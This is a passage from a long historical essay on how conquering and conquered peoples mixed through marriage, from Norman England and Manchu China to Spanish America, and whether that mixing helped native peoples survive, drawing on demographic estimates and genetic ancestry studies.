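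Marriage helped the newcomers take possession of land. According to Our Migration Story, a woman who inherited land from a husband or father killed at Hastings could keep it only if she married a Norman or another Frenchman. Wigot of Wallingford, who guarded an important crossing of the Thames, agreed to his daughter Ealdgyth's marriage to Robert d'Oilly, one of the king's followers. Other women hid in convents. In the late 1070s Archbishop Lanfranc ruled that nuns who had taken refuge there out of fear of the French, rather than religious feeling, were free to leave. Domesday Book mentions love once, in an entry about a soldier who fell in love with a woman who owned land in Norfolk.

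Rank affected who could marry whom. *Women and the Legitimisation of Succession at the Norman Conquest* (2010) finds that lesser lords and knights married English heiresses to legitimize their hold on the manors they had received. The greatest Norman lords lived with the daughters of English magnates without seeking other Normans' approval, much as Cortés's captains did with the daughters of Tlaxcalan lords. The few English magnates who survived could not marry Norman women, because marriage would have admitted them to the Norman upper class.

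There was at least one exception. William gave his niece Judith in marriage to the English earl Waltheof, whom he later executed after a revolt. Our Migration Story treats Judith's marriage as typical and says that most intermarriage took place at the top of society, to make peace. But its only other example at that level is the betrothal of William's daughter to Earl Edwin, who died before the wedding. All the completed marriages it describes between French men and English women were lower down the social scale.

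No one can count these marriages, but Van Houts (2012), in *Intermarriage*, summarises the best indirect evidence, which Cecily Clark drew from personal names. Parents began giving English boys continental names very soon after the conquest, but English names for women lasted longer into the twelfth century. Clark thought the most likely explanation was that many French men had married English women. But names also follow fashion, and an English father who wanted his son to do well under a Norman lord had good reason to give him a Norman name such as William.

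Early in the twelfth century the English and the Normans still seemed far apart. The chronicler Henry of Huntingdon wrote that God had commanded the English to be a people no longer. In 1125 William of Malmesbury, who had one Norman and one English parent, complained that no Englishman was an earl, a bishop or an abbot. But in the 1170s the royal treasurer, Richard FitzNigel, wrote that the two peoples had lived together and intermarried for so long that one could hardly tell who was English and who was Norman. He was speaking only of free people, which left out much of the peasantry.

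Historians disagree about when, between those two dates, "Norman" stopped being a separate identity. Our Migration Story places the change between 1140 and 1150. Greenwald (2017) argues in his thesis, *The Battle of the Standard (1138)*, that assimilation had not yet happened when northern lords of Norman descent and English levies fought the Scots in that battle. He points to the speeches that chroniclers wrote for the battle, which glorify Norman ancestry. One of those chroniclers, Aelred of Rievaulx, wrote his account in the 1150s. In the 1160s he compared King Henry II to a cornerstone joining an English and a Norman wall, and rejoiced that England again had a king, bishops and nobles of English stock. He evidently saw no difficulty in praising both Norman forebears and English identity, so searching for a single date may be a mistake. Hugh Thomas's *The English and the Normans* (2003),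 which Gillingham recommends as very thorough, concludes that hostility lasted well into the twelfth century, but that by the century's end an aristocracy descended largely from the conquerors firmly considered itself English.

Gillingham gives several reasons for this besides marriage. The two peoples had the same religion and broadly similar cultures. William claimed to be the lawful heir of Edward the Confessor, so he kept the English kingdom in being and promised to uphold its law. The Normans seldom kept separate laws for themselves and the English. For a generation the English got little justice in practice, but the promise made it easier for a common law to develop later. Nobody tried to ban mixed marriages, but Gillingham finds no policy of turning either people into the other. Writing in the late twelfth century, Walter Map believed that Henry I had made peace by arranging marriages,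 but Gillingham sees no sign that Henry did this among his barons. Henry did marry Matilda, a descendant of the old English kings, and people mocked the couple with the English names Godric and Godgiva.

The Normans' descendants eventually became English in language and identity, but they kept the land, and few of the old English landowning families still held any. French remained the language of the royal court into the fourteenth century and of the law courts into the sixteenth, and English took in many French words.

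### The Mongols in Iran

Hülegü, a grandson of Chinggis Khan, completed the Mongol conquest of Iran in the 1250s and took Baghdad in 1258. His soldiers brought wives, children and herds, so they had less need than the conquistadors to marry local women. He and his successors, the Ilkhans, mostly married women from Mongol and allied steppe clans, though they also married some daughters of Muslim dynasties that had submitted to them. Islamic law forbids a Muslim woman to marry a non-Muslim man, so the conquered population also had a reason to refuse such marriages, although a ruler could override a refusal.

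The obstacle disappeared when the conquerors changed religion. In 1295 the Mongol prince Ghazan converted to Islam during a war for the throne. Many Mongols in Iran had already converted, and most of the rest followed. Mongol custom sometimes clashed with Islamic law. Ghazan wanted to marry one of his father's widows, which Mongols allowed but Islam prohibits. According to a story told in Egypt, a jurist solved the problem by ruling that Ghazan's father had been a pagan, so his marriage had never been valid.

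The last effective Ilkhan died in 1335 without a son, and the state broke up. By then many Mongols in Iran spoke Turkish, because Turkic nomads shared their pastures and served in the same armies. The Mongols merged with other Muslim nomads more than with the Persian farmers and townspeople, and their language largely died out there. This took about three generations, roughly as long as the fusion in England. But the Mongols had arrived with their families, and much of the merging was due to a shared religion and way of life rather than a shortage of women, the usual explanation.

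Elsewhere, Mongol rulers gave their own daughters to subject kings, which most conquerors avoided. In 1274 the heir to the Korean throne married a daughter of Kublai Khan, who ruled Mongolia and much of China, and later Korean kings had Mongol mothers. Korea kept its own dynasty and government under Mongol supervision, and the dynasty outlasted Mongol power in China. Although the royal families intermarried, neither people absorbed the other.

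### The Manchus in China

The Manchus came from the north-east, took Beijing in 1644, and ruled China as the Qing dynasty until 1912. They numbered a few hundred thousand in a country of more than a hundred million. Like the Mongols, they brought their families. They belonged to the banners, hereditary military divisions that also included Mongol and Chinese households, and many lived on state stipends in walled garrison quarters inside Chinese cities.

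A Qing emperor permitted marriages between Manchus and Chinese in 1648, but the dynasty soon turned against them. Daughters of banner families could not marry Chinese civilians, and they had to present themselves for selection as palace women or princes' brides before they could marry anyone else. Banner men could more easily take Chinese wives or concubines, especially from Chinese households within the banners. Since descent passed through the father, these rules let the Manchus gain Chinese women's children without losing their own women's children to Chinese families. The empress dowager Cixi lifted the restriction in 1902, ten years before the dynasty fell.

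Historians dispute how Chinese the Manchus became in those two and a half centuries. In 1967 Ping-ti Ho named sinicization, the process by which non-Chinese peoples who entered the Chinese-speaking world became Chinese in culture, as one of five major features of the Qing period. Rawski (1996), in *Reenvisioning the Qing*, an address to the Association for Asian Studies, instead favoured the view that the dynasty's success depended on its cultural links with Mongols, Tibetans and other peoples outside the Han Chinese majority. Ho's (1998) angry reply, *In defense of Sinicization*, noted that Rawski admitted to relying on secondary literature, and argued that she had set up a false choice, since the emperors could cultivate the peoples of Inner Asia and still rule China by becoming Chinese in their institutions and learning.

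Later, Rawski (2012) argued that the thesis had served modern Chinese nationalism by letting historians fit periods of foreign rule into one continuous story that led to the modern nation. The debate continues, and Wong (2021), in *Zhong Han's Critique of the New Qing History*, praises a Chinese historian's book as a judicious rebuttal of five American scholars, including Rawski.

Some of the facts favour Ho. The emperors ran the Chinese examination system and patronised Chinese scholarship, and by the eighteenth century they were complaining that bannermen could no longer speak Manchu. But the bannermen still had separate registers, law courts, stipends and neighbourhoods. Another of the five Americans, Mark Elliott, has argued that they lost much of their culture but still thought of themselves as a distinct people. This seems right, and it partly explains why the debate was so heated.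 Ho was mainly concerned with how the Manchus governed and what they learned, and the Americans with whom the Manchus thought they were. Adopting a culture and giving up an identity can happen centuries apart. The Manchus also changed Chinese customs, sometimes by force. In 1645 they ordered Chinese men to shave their foreheads and braid the rest of their hair in a queue, and killed men who refused.

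The Manchus' separate identity became dangerous in the revolution of 1911, when rebels massacred the Manchu garrison in Xi'an and attacked other garrisons. Many Manchus took Chinese surnames and hid their origins. Over ten million people in China now register as Manchu, but only a very few elderly people still speak the language.

### New France and Virginia

The French and the English settled eastern North America at about the same time and dealt with broadly similar native societies, many of which spoke related Algonquian languages. French officials at first encouraged intermarriage. Samuel de Champlain, the founder of Quebec, told native allies in 1633 that young Frenchmen would marry their daughters and the two peoples would become one. The charter of the company that ran the colony had already promised baptised natives the standing of French subjects. In the 1660s Louis XIV's minister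 Jean-Baptiste Colbert urged officials to bring natives into the colony to form a single people with the French, which he expected to be French in language and religion.

Native families had their own terms for marrying the French. When French priests raised the subject with the Huron, who farmed near the Great Lakes, Huron men asked what a husband would give his wife and what she could keep if he went back to France. Few couples married in the way officials hoped, and few claimed the dowries that the Crown set aside for native brides in 1680. Between 1663 and 1673 the Crown also paid for some 800 French women to sail to the colony, and after that most settlers along the St Lawrence River had French wives. By 1709 the governor, Vaudreuil, was warning against mixing bad blood with good.

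The mixing continued farther west, where there were few French women and traders needed native help. A trader who married into a native family gained relatives who would trade with him and protect him, and a wife who could interpret, prepare food and make snowshoes. Few of these couples married in church. Their children often married the children of other such couples, and over several generations some communities became a people, the Métis. They had their own dress and hunting expeditions, and in some places their own language, Michif, which combines Cree verbs with French nouns. A similar population grew up around the trading posts of the English Hudson's Bay Company.

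By 1870 people of mixed descent made up about four-fifths of the settlement at Red River, in what is now Manitoba. Led by Louis Riel, they resisted Canada's attempt to take over the region without their agreement and negotiated its entry as a province. Families then arrived from Ontario, and within twenty years people of mixed descent were less than a tenth of Manitoba's population. Many had moved west after losing land that Canada had promised them. Canada's constitution has recognised the Métis as an Aboriginal people since 1982.

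The best-known mixed marriage in Virginia was between the planter John Rolfe and Pocahontas, the daughter of the paramount chief Powhatan, in 1614. Their marriage brought several years of peace, but few colonists followed Rolfe's example. War broke out in 1622, when Powhatan's successor attacked the settlements and killed about a quarter of the colonists. A second war began in 1644. By the 1690s the colony had about 50,000 English and African inhabitants, and perhaps 3,000 Native people remained within its reach.

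In 1691 Virginia's legislature passed *An Act for Suppressing Outlying Slaves*, which mainly concerned recapturing or killing people who had escaped from slavery. One clause aimed to prevent "that abominable mixture and spurious issue" which the legislators feared from black, mulatto and native people marrying white women. Any free white person who married a black, mulatto or native person had to leave the colony permanently within three months. A 1705 revision replaced banishment with prison and a fine, and no longer mentioned marriage with natives, though another act that year classed the child of a native as a mulatto. Also in 1705, the Virginian historian Robert Beverley regretted that the English had turned down native offers of marriage. He believed that accepting them would have prevented most of the bloodshed.

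Some native ancestry did enter white society. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 defined whiteness strictly, but counted as white anyone whose only non-white ancestry was one-sixteenth native or less. Legislators made this exception for leading families that claimed descent from Pocahontas. Virginia's native communities survived as small minorities, and state officials spent much of the following decades trying to reclassify their members as black.

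The contrast between the two colonies probably owed more to what the colonists wanted from the land than to their laws. The fur trade needed native hunters and their territory, whereas tobacco growers needed the fields themselves and got their labour from English servants and enslaved Africans. Virginia banned mixed marriages more than eighty years after the first settlement, when few natives were left nearby to marry, and such marriages had been rare even before the ban. French encouragement of intermarriage achieved little where French women were available.

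### How far numbers and sex ratios explain the outcomes

| Conquest | Who came | Marriage with the conquered | A few generations later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander in Persia | An army, then Greek settlers | Arranged for officers; common among soldiers | Dynasty of mixed descent, mostly Greek and Macedonian elite |
| Normans in England | A small elite, many of them single men | No ban; heiresses under pressure to marry | One free population that called itself English |
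| Mongols in Iran | Nomad families | Limited until the Mongols became Muslims | Mongols merged with Muslim nomads |
| Manchus in China | Military families | Restricted until 1902, especially for women | Chinese language, separate status |
| French in the western fur country | Male traders | Common, mostly outside church | Métis communities |
| English in Virginia | Mostly men at first, then families | Rare; banned in 1691 | Natives a small minority |

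The Normans and the French traders fit the rule well. Red River comes closest to a controlled test, because the native peoples and the mixed population stayed the same after 1870 while the number of newcomers arriving in families changed. Canada also sent troops and mishandled the land grants, so the families were not the only cause.

Virginia is an exception to the part of the rule about men. For much of the seventeenth century it had several English men for every English woman, yet those men seldom married natives, and the colony displaced the native population. Australia's convict colonies were also mostly male, with the same results. A shortage of women gives men a reason to seek native partners, but they also need regular contact with native families, and settlers fighting their neighbours over land have little of it. In such places men could take native women by force, or could remain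 single, as many Virginian servants did until they died.

The Mongols and Manchus are exceptions to the pattern that conquerors who bring their families displace the conquered. They were too few to do so, and their rulers had no wish to remove the farmers whose taxes they lived on. The Manchus also took on much of the conquered people's culture while restricting marriage with them. Two peoples can therefore come to share much of their language and government with few family ties between them, at least when the conquerors are vastly outnumbered and depend on the conquered to run the country. This weakens the view that fusion needs shared children, although without them the Manchus also remained a separate people for a long time.

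A conquering minority can absorb the people it conquers or be absorbed by them. Arab armies conquered Egypt around 640, and Arabs remained a small minority there for a long time. Muslim men could marry Christian and Jewish women, and their children were legally Muslim. Christians paid a tax that converts could hope to escape, and ambitious men learned Arabic. Over several centuries, most Egyptians became Muslims and nearly all came to speak Arabic. The Mongols who conquered Iran were also a minority, but the people they conquered were Muslims, so under Islamic law a Mongol man had to convert to marry a Muslim woman.

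## Did mixing keep conquered peoples alive?

The argument about AI assumes that marriage and concubinage helped conquered peoples survive, as well as producing mixed families. Spanish America is the best place to test this because the losses there were enormous, and both the losses and the amount of mixing varied greatly between regions. If mixing protected native peoples, they should have fared better where there was more of it, and much of it should have happened before their numbers stopped falling.

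### How large the loss was

Nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, gathered 119 published estimates for seven regions and added them together in every possible combination. The median total was 60.5 million people, and half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They put the population in 1600 at about six million, a fall of 90 per cent. The difference of some 54.5 million, which they describe as deaths, also includes children whom the victims never had, and it can include people whom officials had stopped counting as native.

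Koch and colleagues did not try to judge which estimates were better. Their method also treats errors in different regions as unrelated, but scholars who estimate high or low in one region tend to do the same in others. Henry Dobyns gave very high figures for most of the hemisphere, and Ángel Rosenblat gave very low ones. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

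The dispute is fiercest over Mexico. The Spaniards took their first comprehensive census there in 1568, almost fifty years after smallpox arrived, so researchers have to work backwards to estimate the population in 1519. Rosenblat distrusted the early tribute records and estimated 4.5 million. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah relied on those records and estimated about 25 million for central Mexico alone. To estimate population from tribute, a researcher has to put a money value on the goods each town paid, assume an average payment per household, assume a household size, and add the people who were exempt. If each of these four steps makes the estimate a quarter too high, the final figure is almost two and a half times the true number. Rudolph Zambardino later worked through the uncertainties in Cook and Borah's method and got a range of 2.2 to 28 million.

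McCaa (1995), in *¿Fue el siglo XVI una catástrofe demográfica para México?*, describes a "war of numbers" between maximalists and minimalists. The archaeologist Rebecca Storey suspects that researchers' views on how complex native societies were have influenced which side they take. McCaa's compilation, *Table 2. Demographic Disaster in Mexico*, lists population losses between 1519 and 1595 ranging from 22 per cent (Rosenblat) to as much as 95 per cent (Cook and Borah). Most of the disagreement is about the population in 1519. Estimates for Mexico as a whole range from 4.5 to 30 million for that year, but only from 1.1 to 3.5 million for 1595.

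Regional differences are less controversial than the totals. In 1985 the geographer Linda Newson compared the fate of native groups across the Spanish colonies in *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America*. Researchers usually express the loss as the ratio of the population before the conquest to the population left afterwards. For Peru between the 1520s and 1571, one estimate Newson cites is 58 to 1 on the coast and 3.4 to 1 in the highlands. Another, for 1520 to 1630, is about 17 to 1 on the coast and 4 to 1 in the highlands. Cook and Borah's figures for central Mexico between 1518 and 1568 are about 48 to 1 on the coast and less than 7 to 1 on the high plateau. These ratios depend on the disputed starting totals, but Newson found no one who challenged the difference between coast and highlands.

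Native populations also recovered at very different times. They began to grow in the 1620s and 1630s in much of central Mexico, in the last quarter of the seventeenth century in Central America, and only in the second half of the eighteenth century in the central Andes. In Colombia, and probably in Chile, Paraguay and Venezuela, the decline continued until the end of colonial rule. On Hispaniola, where estimates for 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million, about 30,000 native people remained twenty-five years later, and Newson writes that they were virtually extinct by the middle of the sixteenth century.

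### What genomes record

Genetic studies can show how much mixing took place and which side supplied the mothers. Most of our chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent, and these ordinary chromosomes reflect all of a person's ancestors. Mitochondrial DNA, a small loop of DNA outside the cell's nucleus, passes only from mother to child, so it traces a single line of mothers. The Y chromosome passes from father to son and traces a single line of fathers. Women have two X chromosomes, one from each parent, while men have one, from their mother, so X chromosomes spend about two-thirds of their history in women. If native ancestry is higher on the X than on the ordinary chromosomes, more of a population's native ancestors were women than men.

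Geneticists estimate ancestry by comparing people's DNA with that of reference groups whose ancestors lived on one continent. *Geographic Patterns of Genome Admixture in Latin American Mestizos* (Wang, Ray and colleagues, 2008) covers 249 people from 13 mostly mestizo populations in seven countries, using 678 markers on the non-sex chromosomes and 29 on the X. The researchers avoided cities with heavy recent immigration from other continents. *Genomic Insights into the Ancestry and Demographic History of South America* (Homburger, Moreno-Estrada and colleagues, 2015) covers 436 people of mixed ancestry from five countries, with much denser markers. *Ancestry, admixture and fitness in Colombian genomes* (Rishishwar, Conley and colleagues, 2015) uses 60 whole genomes from Medellín. For the Caribbean, *A continuum of admixture in the Western Hemisphere* (Mathias, Taub and colleagues, 2016) includes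 Dominicans and Puerto Ricans among 642 people whose genomes were sequenced for asthma research.

| Population | Average native ancestry | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Salta, north-western Argentina | about 70% | Wang and colleagues |
| Peru | 68% | Homburger and colleagues |
| Ecuador | 50% | Homburger and colleagues |
| Chile | 39% | Homburger and colleagues |
| Argentina | 28% | Homburger and colleagues |
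| Colombia | 27% | Homburger and colleagues |
| Central Valley of Costa Rica | about 20% | Wang and colleagues |
| Medellín, Colombia | 18% | Rishishwar and colleagues |
| Puerto Rico | 12% | Mathias and colleagues |
| Dominican Republic | 9% | Mathias and colleagues |

These figures are averages for particular samples, some of which are far from typical of their country. Mathias and colleagues recruited only people who reported African ancestry, so their figures may understate native ancestry on the islands. Homburger and colleagues sampled only 19 Ecuadorians. The gap between Salta and Argentina as a whole is partly due to the 4.7 million immigrants, almost half of them Italian, who arrived in Argentina between 1880 and 1930. Rishishwar and colleagues used East Asian genomes to stand in for native American ones because the first Americans came from Asia. This is a rough substitute, but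 their result is close to the figure of about 20 per cent that Wang and colleagues found for the same city.

All four groups of researchers found signs that the native ancestors were disproportionately women. In Medellín and the Central Valley of Costa Rica, most of the ancestry on the ordinary chromosomes is European, but the mitochondrial DNA is almost entirely native. Wang and colleagues found that the imbalance was greatest where few native people had lived before the conquest.

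*Evaluating the Impact of Sex-Biased Genetic Admixture in the Americas* (Ongaro, Molinaro and colleagues, 2021) tested how far such results depend on the method by applying three ways of estimating ancestry to more than 5,000 people from 17 populations. All three gave higher native ancestry on the X in seven populations, including samples from Mexico, Chile and Colombia, although for some of these, one method's result failed a stricter statistical test. For two Peruvian samples, one method gave the opposite result, probably because it had too few X-chromosome markers. The studies also disagree about African ancestry. Wang and colleagues found it higher on the X in every population, as if it had come mainly through women, whereas Rishishwar and colleagues found that more of it came through men in Medellín.

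*Genetic Ancestry and Population Structure Across Ecuador* (González-Andrade, 2026), a review of twelve studies published between 1999 and 2024, found a similar pattern. Maternal lines were mostly native, while paternal lines were more often European or African, and native ancestry was generally higher in the highlands. The review did not pool the figures because the studies used different markers and reference groups.

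### A worked example

Suppose that the native share was 90 per cent among the women who founded a colonial town (*f* = 0.9) and 10 per cent among the men (*m* = 0.1). Mothers and fathers contribute equally to the non-sex chromosomes, so the expected native ancestry there is (*f* + *m*)/2, or 50 per cent. Mothers contribute two-thirds of the X chromosomes, so the expected native ancestry there is (2*f* + *m*)/3, or about 63 per cent. If the townspeople then marry only each other, about 90 per cent of their mitochondrial DNA and 10 per cent of their Y chromosomes will be native, apart from chance variation in who has children.

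Researchers run this calculation backwards. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that *f* − *m* is six times the difference between the X and the ordinary chromosomes. Here that difference is about 13.3 percentage points, which gives the original gap of 80 points between the mothers and the fathers. Multiplying by six also magnifies errors, so an error of two points on the X becomes an error of twelve points in the estimated gap. Two of the methods that Ongaro and colleagues compared differed by as much as 5.6 points on the X, so the direction of the bias is much more reliable than its exact size.

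A population can also keep its native maternal lines while losing most of its other native ancestry. Suppose every mother in a town's first generation is native and every father Spanish, so their children have 50 per cent native ancestry. In each later generation all the mothers are local, but 40 per cent of the fathers are new arrivals from Spain. Since fathers supply half the ancestry, native ancestry falls by a fifth each generation, from 50 per cent to 40, 32, 26 and then 20, while the mitochondrial DNA remains entirely native. The result looks much like Medellín or the Central Valley of Costa Rica, and Wang and colleagues suggest continuing immigration by European men as one reason for the pattern there.

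These percentages reflect only ancestors who have living descendants, so they don't measure how many others died without any. A thousand native women and a thousand Spanish men could found a population of several million with 50 per cent native ancestry, even if a hundred thousand other native people in the same valley had died childless. High native ancestry in a modern population is therefore not evidence that mixing saved many of the people alive at the conquest.

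### How mixing lowers the count

Mixing can also make a native population appear to die out faster than it did. Colonial officials counted the people they called Indians because those people owed tribute and labour. When they recorded a native woman's child as a mestizo, they left the child out of that count.

Suppose a community has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and every woman has two children who grow up. In each generation, one native woman in ten has her children with an outsider, and officials record those children as mestizos. The mestizos marry one another and also replace themselves. After five generations the recorded native population has fallen from 2,000 to about 1,180, a drop of 41 per cent that a historian with only the tribute lists would take for a catastrophe. But nobody has died early, and the total number of people is still 2,000. The other 820 are mestizos with half their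 ancestry from the community, so about 80 per cent of the original native ancestry remains.

Newson lists mixing as one of four broad causes of native decline, along with disease, ill-treatment and the disruption of native economies and societies. She argues that in Mexico the growth of the mixed population held back the growth of the native one, even after conditions had improved.

Reclassification is much too small an effect to explain the sixteenth-century population collapse. Even if Mexico had only 4.5 million people in 1519, reclassification could explain a fall to 1.5 million only if about three million people were of mixed descent by 1600, and colonial records show nothing close to that. Reclassification mattered more from the seventeenth century on, as mestizos became numerous and more native people had reason to pass as mestizos to escape tribute.

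Some misclassification went the other way, since mixed children raised in their mothers' communities made the native population look larger. Homburger and colleagues found some European ancestry in their native American reference samples and had to exclude people with more than 10 per cent from part of their analysis. So mixing added some people to native communities, but no one knows how many.

### Labour, numbers, disease and distance

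The conquerors' need for labour and tribute may be one reason why some native peoples survived in large numbers and others did not. When the Crown banned most native slavery in 1542 and tried to limit the demands that colonists could make, it was partly responding to pressure from Dominican friars and partly trying to preserve its workforce. Newson thinks that these laws help explain why mainland South America, most of which Spain colonised later, did not repeat the disaster of the Caribbean.

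But needing workers did not always make employers look after them. Under the encomienda, and under the rotating forced labour that largely replaced it, an employer had native workers only for a limited time, so he had little reason to keep them healthy. At its height, forced labour sent 13,000 men a year to the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. An observer claimed in 1609 that the districts supplying them had lost between half and two-thirds of their people since 1581, though many of the missing had probably fled. In Mexico the decline in population was so steep that the system could not supply enough men, and employers had to compete for free workers with better pay and food. By the end of the colonial period, free workers in Mexican silver mines earned about eight times as much as forced ones. Demand for labour helped native people most where they were scarce enough to bargain.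 Where employers could replace the dead, as Caribbean colonists did with captives from other islands and later with enslaved Africans, demand for labour could kill them. (Whether AI systems would need people in either way is a separate question.)

The size and organisation of native societies probably mattered more. A loss of 90 per cent leaves a million people out of ten million, but only 2,000 out of 20,000, and a group of 2,000 may then lose so many people to a single slave raid that the rest can't find spouses or keep their customs going. Newson argues that large farming societies also had an advantage because the Spaniards could rule them through their own lords and leave most villages in place. Peoples who lived by hunting or shifting cultivation had no such lords, and the Spaniards often left them to missionaries, who gathered survivors of many groups into one settlement and changed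 how they ate, worked and married. Some missions in Baja California held members of up to thirty bands. Newson thinks that groups in missions lost more people than groups under forced labour, even though the work was lighter, because mission life destroyed their societies. After the missionaries left, most of the people became labourers on estates or in towns and soon merged into colonial society. In these cases people mixed only after their own community had broken up.

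Disease was the largest cause of death on most accounts, and it can explain the scale of the loss even without the effects of policy. Koch and colleagues point out that at least eight major diseases arrived one after another. If each killed 30 per cent of the people still alive, and births didn't make up the losses, about 94 per cent would be dead after the eighth. Survivors were often immune, and in later generations people caught these diseases as children, so populations could eventually recover. Livi‐Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, notes that conquerors, officials and missionaries at the time also blamed forced labour, overwork, social dislocation and war. These explanations are compatible, because hungry and exhausted people are more likely to die of measles, and patients who might have lived die when nobody in their village is well enough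 to fetch water.

Disease can't easily explain why coastal peoples fared so much worse than highland peoples, though. Malaria and yellow fever thrive in hot lowlands, but malaria probably came to the Americas only around the middle of the seventeenth century, and the first well-documented yellow fever epidemic struck Yucatán in 1648. Most lowland populations had collapsed long before then. Smallpox spreads well in cool, dry country and in crowded settlements, which should have made the highlands more dangerous. Newson suspects commercial farming is part of the answer. Coastal land could grow sugar and other export crops, and colonists there took more land and demanded more labor.

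Mixing might have saved lives directly if European or African parents passed on resistance to Old World diseases. This is the best biological argument that mixing protected people, but the evidence for it is thin. Koch and colleagues report that researchers have not shown that genetic differences made the epidemics more severe among native Americans. Rishishwar and colleagues did find that people in Medellín had inherited more African DNA than expected around one immune gene, and unusual proportions of each ancestry around several others. They suggest that natural selection may have favoured useful variants from each continent. But they sampled 60 people from one city, and they warn that immune genes lie close together on the chromosomes, which complicates the statistics. If they are right, some mixed descendants were more likely to survive, but this would not mean that people in their native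 grandmothers' villages were too.

Distance from the colonists also helped. In Honduras and Nicaragua, the native population fell by ratios of about 24 to 1 and 40 to 1 in the areas Spaniards colonised in the sixteenth century, but by perhaps a third to a half in the areas they didn't. Some Amazonian groups survived the colonial period because they lived so far away, though slave raids and epidemics destroyed others. People in remote places had less contact of every kind with Spaniards, including marriage, so their survival is hard to reconcile with the idea that mixing was what protected people.

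### The Andes, Mesoamerica and the Caribbean

The comparison between Mexico and Peru offers the best evidence in favour of mixing. Central Mexico had more contact between Spaniards and natives and more mestizos, and its native population began to recover more than a century before Peru's. Newson explains these differences by the labour systems. Free labour in Mexico drew native people to estates, towns and mines, where they had better food and pay and met people of other origins. Peru kept forced labour, with its poor conditions, until the end of the colonial period, and its people remained more separate. In her account, better conditions produced both the recovery and much of the mixing. Newson calls this account controversial and says nobody had compared the effects of the different labour systems. If she is right, mixing may still have helped, but the recovery can be explained without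 it.

Timing also counts against a large benefit. Even at its lowest point, the native population in both regions was still far larger than the mixed one, so most of the survivors belonged to native communities and had few or no Spanish ancestors. Genetic dating supports the same conclusion. Long stretches of DNA from one continent break up a little in each generation, so their length gives a rough date for mixing. Wang and colleagues estimate that mixing in their 13 populations occurred on average between 6 and 14 generations ago, and Homburger and colleagues put the colonial mixing in South America 9 to 14 generations ago. At 25 to 30 years per generation, the earliest of these dates falls between about 1560 and 1630, when most of the deaths in Mexico had already occurred. But Wang and colleagues' method assumes a single episode of mixing, so later mixing can mask smaller early episodes.

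Large communities with little European ancestry still live in the Andean highlands and in southern Mexico and Guatemala. They are the strongest evidence that conquered peoples could survive without mixing much. These peoples were numerous, and many kept some of their land and their own village leaders. Colonial officials also had a reason to keep the villages going, because villages supplied forced labour and tribute, though these demands did the villagers great harm.

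The genetic studies also suggest that survival caused mixing rather than the reverse. Wang and colleagues found that present-day mestizos tend to have more native ancestry in regions where native people lived more densely before the conquest. The rank correlation is moderate (0.57, where 1 is a perfect match) and is based on only 13 populations in three density groups. Mestizos' native ancestry also tends to resemble that of nearby native groups. This fits a simple account in which mestizos have more native ancestry where more native women and men survived, had children with them, and kept joining the mixed population over several centuries.

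Mixing on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola began in the 1490s, well before the marriage decree of 1514, but it did not save native society. Most of the collapse came before smallpox, which probably reached the island only at the end of 1518. There were earlier outbreaks of disease, but gold mining, forced labour and hunger must have caused much of the damage. Mixing may even have made things slightly worse for native communities, because women whom Spaniards took into their households seldom had children with native men. The population was already failing to replace itself, so losing even a modest number of young women mattered.

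Mixing was clearly not enough to save a people under the conditions on Hispaniola, though this doesn't prove that it offered no protection elsewhere. The island was small enough to leave few places to hide, and its conquest came before the Crown had tried any serious restraint. Some native ancestry did survive through mixing, disproportionately through women. The Dominicans whom Mathias and colleagues sampled have about 9 per cent native ancestry on average. Some who identify as Taíno argue that this amounts to the survival of a people, but that is a separate question from whether mixing kept a native society going.

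Some mainland regions resemble the Caribbean more than the Andes. In Paraguay the native population kept declining, and an essentially mestizo one replaced it. Around Medellín and in central Costa Rica, where there were fewer native people to begin with, native societies also shrank drastically, and much of the native ancestry there now comes through mixed families. Mixing explains nearly all of the native ancestry that remains in the general population of such places, but it explains little about why anyone survived the first hundred years, when survival depended mostly on the epidemics and the mines.

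In the Andes and Mesoamerica, where most of the survivors lived, mixing can explain only a small part of native survival. There it mainly gave several million later people both native and European ancestors, and moved some people out of communities that were already surviving. So the second step of the argument, that fusion helped the conquered survive, is true of some families and their descendants but not of most conquered peoples as groups. A conquest that allowed no mixing would have removed a last resort for people whose own societies had failed, but it would probably have changed little in the villages of highland Peru or Guatemala.

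## Does a people survive if it is absorbed?

Whether the native people of Hispaniola survived depends on what survival means. Many Dominicans descend in part from them, but they speak Spanish, and few think of themselves as native. Most historians have said that the native islanders ceased to exist as a people, though some descendants disagree.

### Absorption as elimination

Intermarriage can give conquerors a reason to spare their native relatives, but the historian Patrick Wolfe saw it as one way of eliminating native people in colonies whose settlers came to stay. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argued that such settlers want the land more than the labour of the people living on it, and that native people are an obstacle because they have a prior claim. Killing them removes that claim, and so does absorbing them into settler society, because people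 who no longer count as native cannot claim land as natives. Wolfe listed mixed marriage, religious conversion, boarding schools, child removal and the division of communal land into private plots alongside frontier killing. In an interview, The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism*, he described assimilation as "a way of getting rid of them by converting them into settlers".

He found support in the way white Americans classified mixed children. A child with one black and one white parent counted as black, which under slavery often gave the owner another slave. A child with one native and one white parent counted as less native, and descendants with enough white ancestors did not count as native at all, which left fewer people with a claim to land.

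Both views of mixing can be true of the same marriage. A settler may protect his native wife and her children, while the marriage leaves her community with fewer recognised members. Wolfe was writing about what happens to the group, and he didn't regard every policy of absorption as genocide. He thought historians should distinguish the drive to eliminate native societies from genocide, though the first has sometimes become the second.

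His argument fits Australia and much of North America better than colonial Spanish America, where the Crown drew part of its revenue from native tribute and so had a reason to keep native villages and the legal category of "Indian". Many historians also think that accounts like his make elimination look inevitable and understate what native people did to prevent it.

Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, would have applied it to much of what Wolfe described. He used it to mean a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a national group's life, including its language, religion, institutions and livelihood, so that the group would disappear. Mass killing was only one means of doing this. In Lemkin's account, the oppressor destroys the group's way of life and then imposes his own.

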